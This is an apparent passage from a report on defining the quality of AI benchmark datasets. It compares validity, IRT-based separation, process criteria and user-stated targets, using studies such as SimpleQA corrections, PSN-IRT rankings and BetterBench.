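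The researchers removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12%, because of conflicting sources. This isn't an estimate of SimpleQA's error rate, because when the researchers chose between similar questions at earlier stages, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. Such questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

Models that can search the web get nearly perfect scores, which is good evidence that most of the final answer keys are right. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Haas and colleagues had used models with web search to find the conflicting sources.

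The ranking of the 13 models changed very little. The top five kept their places and only two pairs swapped, with DeepSeek R1 moving ahead of Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models lost at least 4 points, and GPT-4o lost 3.5.

The way the researchers chose hard questions may explain part of these losses. Selecting questions that GPT-4o had failed would lower its score even if every answer key was correct. The newer Claude models may share some knowledge gaps with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the selection could have lowered their scores too. Scores for every model at each stage would help separate this effect from that of the corrections, but Haas and colleagues report scores at each stage only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

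## Why is there no agreed definition of quality?

Researchers don't agree on what makes a good dataset because they use datasets for different jobs, and a change that helps with one job can hurt another. Four common definitions are that a good dataset represents a clearly defined ability, that it separates models well, that its makers followed a sound process, and that it meets targets its user has stated.

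### A clearly defined ability

Bean and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether its scores are evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. The best argument for this definition is that no other quality can make up for measuring the wrong thing. A dataset with perfect answer keys and widely spread scores will still mislead people if it is called a reasoning test but mostly measures memory.

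Their 2025 review examined how well existing benchmarks meet this standard. The search started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

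Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Although 78.2% defined the ability they tested, almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from the data that was easiest to get. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

Convenient data can misrepresent an ability in ways that are easy to overlook. The AIME mathematics contest doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

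Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking that a strict answer format isn't causing the failures.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, and verify their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
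5. Test for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty, and justify the number of items.
7. Study models' mistakes to see whether they come from a lack of the ability.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

Checking the items is only one part of the third recommendation, so a benchmark could follow almost all of this advice and still have many wrong answers in its key. It can also be hard to tell whether a benchmark meets the standard. Two experts independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement (kappa) averaged only 0.52.

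### Scores that separate models

Researchers who use item response theory (IRT) tend to judge a dataset by how precisely it measures differences between models. People often use benchmarks to choose a model, and a dataset on which all the candidates get the same score can't help them, however well it represents an ability. Precision is also a practical criterion because researchers can calculate it from results without first settling what "reasoning" means.

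*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 12 models' results on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate the four properties of each item in the four-parameter IRT model: discrimination, difficulty, guessing rate (the floor) and feasibility (the ceiling). The paper uses these estimates to calculate each item's Fisher information and its headroom, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer is still rising at the best model's ability level.

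The table ranks the benchmarks on each measure, with 1 as the best. The total is the sum of the six ranks.

| Benchmark | Total | Difficulty | Feasibility | Discrimination | Guessing | Information | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SimpleQA | 23 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| TheoremQA | 29 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MBPP | 31 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MATH | 31 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
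| GPQA-Diamond | 32 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU | 40 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| HellaSwag | 43 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| ARC | 49 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

No benchmark does well on every measure. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has the best total but ranks ninth for feasibility. GPQA-Diamond is first for headroom and information but last for discrimination.

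Some of this conflict may come from the method. The ranking by difficulty is almost the exact reverse of the ranking by feasibility, with a correlation of −0.95. If all 12 models fail an item, we can't tell from their results whether it is very hard or impossible to answer. The software also has to estimate four properties of each item from only 12 right-or-wrong results. Land and Bikel had trouble estimating the ceiling even with 114 models. The table is therefore weak evidence that hard questions are necessarily less answerable.

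Zhou and colleagues also tested whether selecting better items would improve the ranking. They compared rankings of the stronger models with a ranking from two public websites where people vote for the response they prefer. The agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.24 with all the items and 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative ones. These values imply that they compared seven models, and that the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings rose from 13 to 20 out of 21.

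This is a large improvement, but it is based on only seven models, and results from the same models determined which items were the most informative. The comparison also relied on votes from outside the benchmarks. Votes show which responses people prefer, while a mathematics or science benchmark may be supposed to measure a different ability.

### A sound process

A dataset's makers can also earn trust by the way they build, document and maintain it. *BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment of 24 benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of models, and drew up 46 criteria, including whether subject experts took part, whether the evaluation code is available and whether users can report problems.

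A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. MMLU had the lowest average of the 24 benchmarks, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy way to replicate their published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

The main advantage of judging the process is that outsiders can do it without knowing the subject or running any models. A good process also makes other problems easier to find, because it lets people see and audit the items and code.

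However, a careful process doesn't guarantee a good dataset. Reuel and colleagues didn't assess construct validity, because that would take experts in each field. They also gave all criteria equal weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as involving subject experts. They acknowledge that developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria, and that the assessment can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

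Judging datasets by process and by separation can lead to opposite conclusions. Reuel and colleagues scored MMLU below HellaSwag and ARC, but MMLU ranks above both in the PSN-IRT totals.

### Targets that the user states

In Luo and colleagues' RefineLab, a dataset is better the closer it comes to the topic and difficulty targets its user has chosen. The best argument for this view is that no mix of topics or level of difficulty is correct in itself. Nobody can say how much of a chemistry test should be about organic chemistry without knowing what the test is for. Once someone has set a target, anyone can measure how far the dataset is from it.

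NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) applies a similar idea to testing whole AI systems. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own objectives.

The weakness of this definition is that a dataset can satisfy it by meeting a bad target. If the user sets targets only for topics and difficulty, a dataset can also satisfy it even though a fifth of its answer keys are wrong.

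### Three datasets, four verdicts

Three invented datasets can serve as examples. The first has 1,000 requests drawn at random from a chatbot's logs, such as "make this email friendlier". The second has 200 expert puzzles that every leading model failed in the builders' tests. The third has 300 easy arithmetic and reading questions with no errors, and leading models answer nearly all of them correctly.

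| Definition | Everyday requests | Expert puzzles | Error-free easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents a defined ability | Yes, if the ability is handling ordinary requests | Doubtful, since "things models failed" isn't an ability | Yes, for basic arithmetic and reading |
| Separates leading models | Poorly | Well, once models solve some of them | Hardly at all |
| Sound process | Possible, but privacy may prevent publication | Possible, but few people can check the answers | Possible, and easiest to check |
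| Meets stated targets | Yes, if the target is the mix of real requests | Yes, if the target is very hard items | Yes, if the target is no errors |

Each dataset fits some definitions better than others, and all three can meet a suitable target.

### Which conflicts are real?

The clearest conflict is between representing everyday use and separating the leading models. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 everyday requests, and 900 are so easy that models A and B both handle all of them. On the 100 hard ones, A succeeds on 70 and B on 60, including 25 where only A succeeds and 15 where only B does. A leads by one percentage point overall, with a standard error of √40 / 1,000, or about 0.63 points. The lead is about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant.

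If all 1,000 requests were hard, A would lead by 10 points, or five standard errors. But the models would score about 70% and 60%. Those scores would measure how the models handle rare requests and badly understate how often they satisfy users.

Careful sampling can ease this conflict. The builder could use 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones, and weight the results so that the easy ones count for 90% of the score. A's expected lead would again be one point, but its standard error would fall to 0.28 points, so the lead would be about 3.5 standard errors. This works only if the builder can tell in advance which requests are hard and knows how common they are.

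If two models are equally good at everyday requests, a tie is the correct result and the test doesn't need fixing. A test that separates them must be measuring some other difference.

Making tasks realistic also conflicts with making answers easy to grade. A request to make an email friendlier has no single correct answer, so a builder who wants an error-free answer key will tend to leave it out. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards abilities that machines can easily score. Everyday requests also mix several skills, which makes it hard to follow the advice to measure one ability at a time.

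Making evaluation data public can conflict with protecting it from contamination. Reuel and colleagues give credit for accessible data, whereas Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. A builder can do both by publishing only part of the dataset, but outsiders cannot check the private part as thoroughly.

Difficulty and correctness conflict mostly because expert-level answers are expensive to check. Using a sound process also doesn't prevent a dataset from being representative, difficult or correct.

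### Quality relative to purpose

A natural compromise is to call a dataset good or bad only for a stated purpose. Everyday requests would then be good for predicting how well a model will serve users, puzzles for tracking progress at the frontier, and easy items for checking that a model doesn't fail at simple tasks.

Official guidance tends to support this view. NAAIMES tells evaluators to decide first why they are evaluating, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows". *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging validity, similarly starts with the claim someone wants to make. The evaluator decides whether the claim is about a construct or a criterion (an observable outcome), and then states the claim explicitly.

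One objection to judging a dataset by its purpose is that developers can choose a convenient one. A company that finds almost no organic chemistry in its general chemistry test could rename it a test of physical chemistry and call it excellent. In the extreme case, a developer could define the purpose as measuring performance on the dataset itself, which any dataset does perfectly.

Declaring the purpose in advance makes this harder. NAAIMES says evaluators should specify an evaluation's purpose before they develop or run it, and include that purpose in their reports. A narrow purpose also limits what the developer can claim, so the company could no longer advertise a high score as evidence that its model is good at chemistry.

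Another objection is that people reuse datasets for purposes their makers never intended. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks included data from existing benchmarks. People also sometimes keep using datasets that no longer serve their original purpose. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023. Researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

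Limiting the claims people make from benchmark scores partly addresses this problem. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning. Reuel and colleagues' criteria include whether a benchmark's makers explain how people should and shouldn't interpret its scores.

Such limits are easy to ignore. Reuel and colleagues point out that the announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both MMLU and GPQA without mentioning that the two benchmarks differ in quality. NIST says that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting" and lists this as an open research question.

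### What item-level results add

Item-level results, which show how each model did on each item, let people check whether a dataset suits a new purpose. With these results, but not with an overall score alone, a drug company could calculate scores on only the organic chemistry questions, and a researcher could remove flawed items and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish these results routinely. They have started a public collection called OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses and scores.

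One analysis compared results from 66 older models on 567 MMLU items with results from 72 newer models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. For each item, it calculated the correlation between models' results on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. MMLU-Pro had far fewer items with low or negative correlations, which supports its developers' claim that it is less noisy. But some such items remained despite expert review, and many other items were very easy for the newer models.

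Item-level results can also show that a dataset doesn't serve its declared purpose. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is supposed to measure simple deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to answer what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these items by which models tended to get them right. The three clusters they found mostly reflected which animal was the correct answer.

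This suggests that the scores partly depended on which animals each model tended to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening, would get an item right without making any deduction whenever "wolf" is the correct answer. The overall score would not reveal this, and neither would checking the answer keys, which could all be right.

The main objection to publishing item-level data is contamination, so some researchers recommend encrypting test items or limiting access to them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to those who control the data, and that openness lets more people detect contamination. This reply is stronger for datasets that are already public than for new ones, where publication could spoil the test.

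The owner of a private dataset could publish topic labels and a table of which models got which items right, without publishing the questions. Other researchers could then make paired comparisons, apply item response theory (IRT) and reweight the topics, and the data would reveal little that a model could memorise. They couldn't confirm that an answer in the key is wrong, because that requires reading the question.

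### Why a composite index doesn't settle the question

Another possible compromise is to measure several qualities and combine them into one number. People then argue about which qualities to include and how much each should count, instead of how to define quality.

A 2026 survey by Gómez and colleagues proposes the Benchmark Quality Assurance Index, which combines scores for annotation, clarity, standardisation, reproducibility, robustness, coverage and fairness. None of these seven scores measures how well a benchmark separates models. *Benchmark²* calculates its quality score entirely from models' results. The same dataset could therefore score well on one index and badly on the other, even if neither index contains a mistake.

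Gómez and colleagues applied their index to 30 benchmarks, with three evaluators scoring each one. They set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the importance of criteria two at a time and a formula turns their judgements into weights. They then varied the weights by 10% to 50% in 1,000 simulated trials. This kind of test can show whether the results depend on the exact weights, but not whether the index leaves out something important, because a missing quality has a weight of zero in every trial.

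Different weights can greatly change the order of the datasets in the PSN-IRT totals. Chinese SimpleQA comes first when all six ranks count equally, but GPQA-Diamond comes first when only headroom and information count. When only discrimination and feasibility count, GSM8K comes first and GPQA-Diamond ties for last.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. The rankings by headroom and by information are strongly correlated (0.88), so including both nearly counts one quality twice. An index can still be a useful summary if it shows the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own weights.

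### Does official guidance set thresholds?

Official guidance on benchmark quality mostly describes good practice and leaves evaluators to set numerical thresholds. NIST's announcement of its January 2026 draft guidance mentions no minimum standard for coverage, difficulty or correctness.

The NAAIMES guidance sets no thresholds either. It says evaluators can use power analysis to judge whether there are enough items to detect the differences they care about. It also tells them to compare automated grading with human judgements on a representative sample of responses, but doesn't say how closely the two should agree.

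NAAIMES also mentions the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results reflect what the test is supposed to measure, rather than faults in its design. External validity means the results hold outside the test. These requirements apply to evaluations as a whole, so they don't set a maximum error rate for a dataset.

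A single quality threshold would be hard to justify because a dataset with a 5% error rate may be good enough to rank models but not to show that a model almost never fails.
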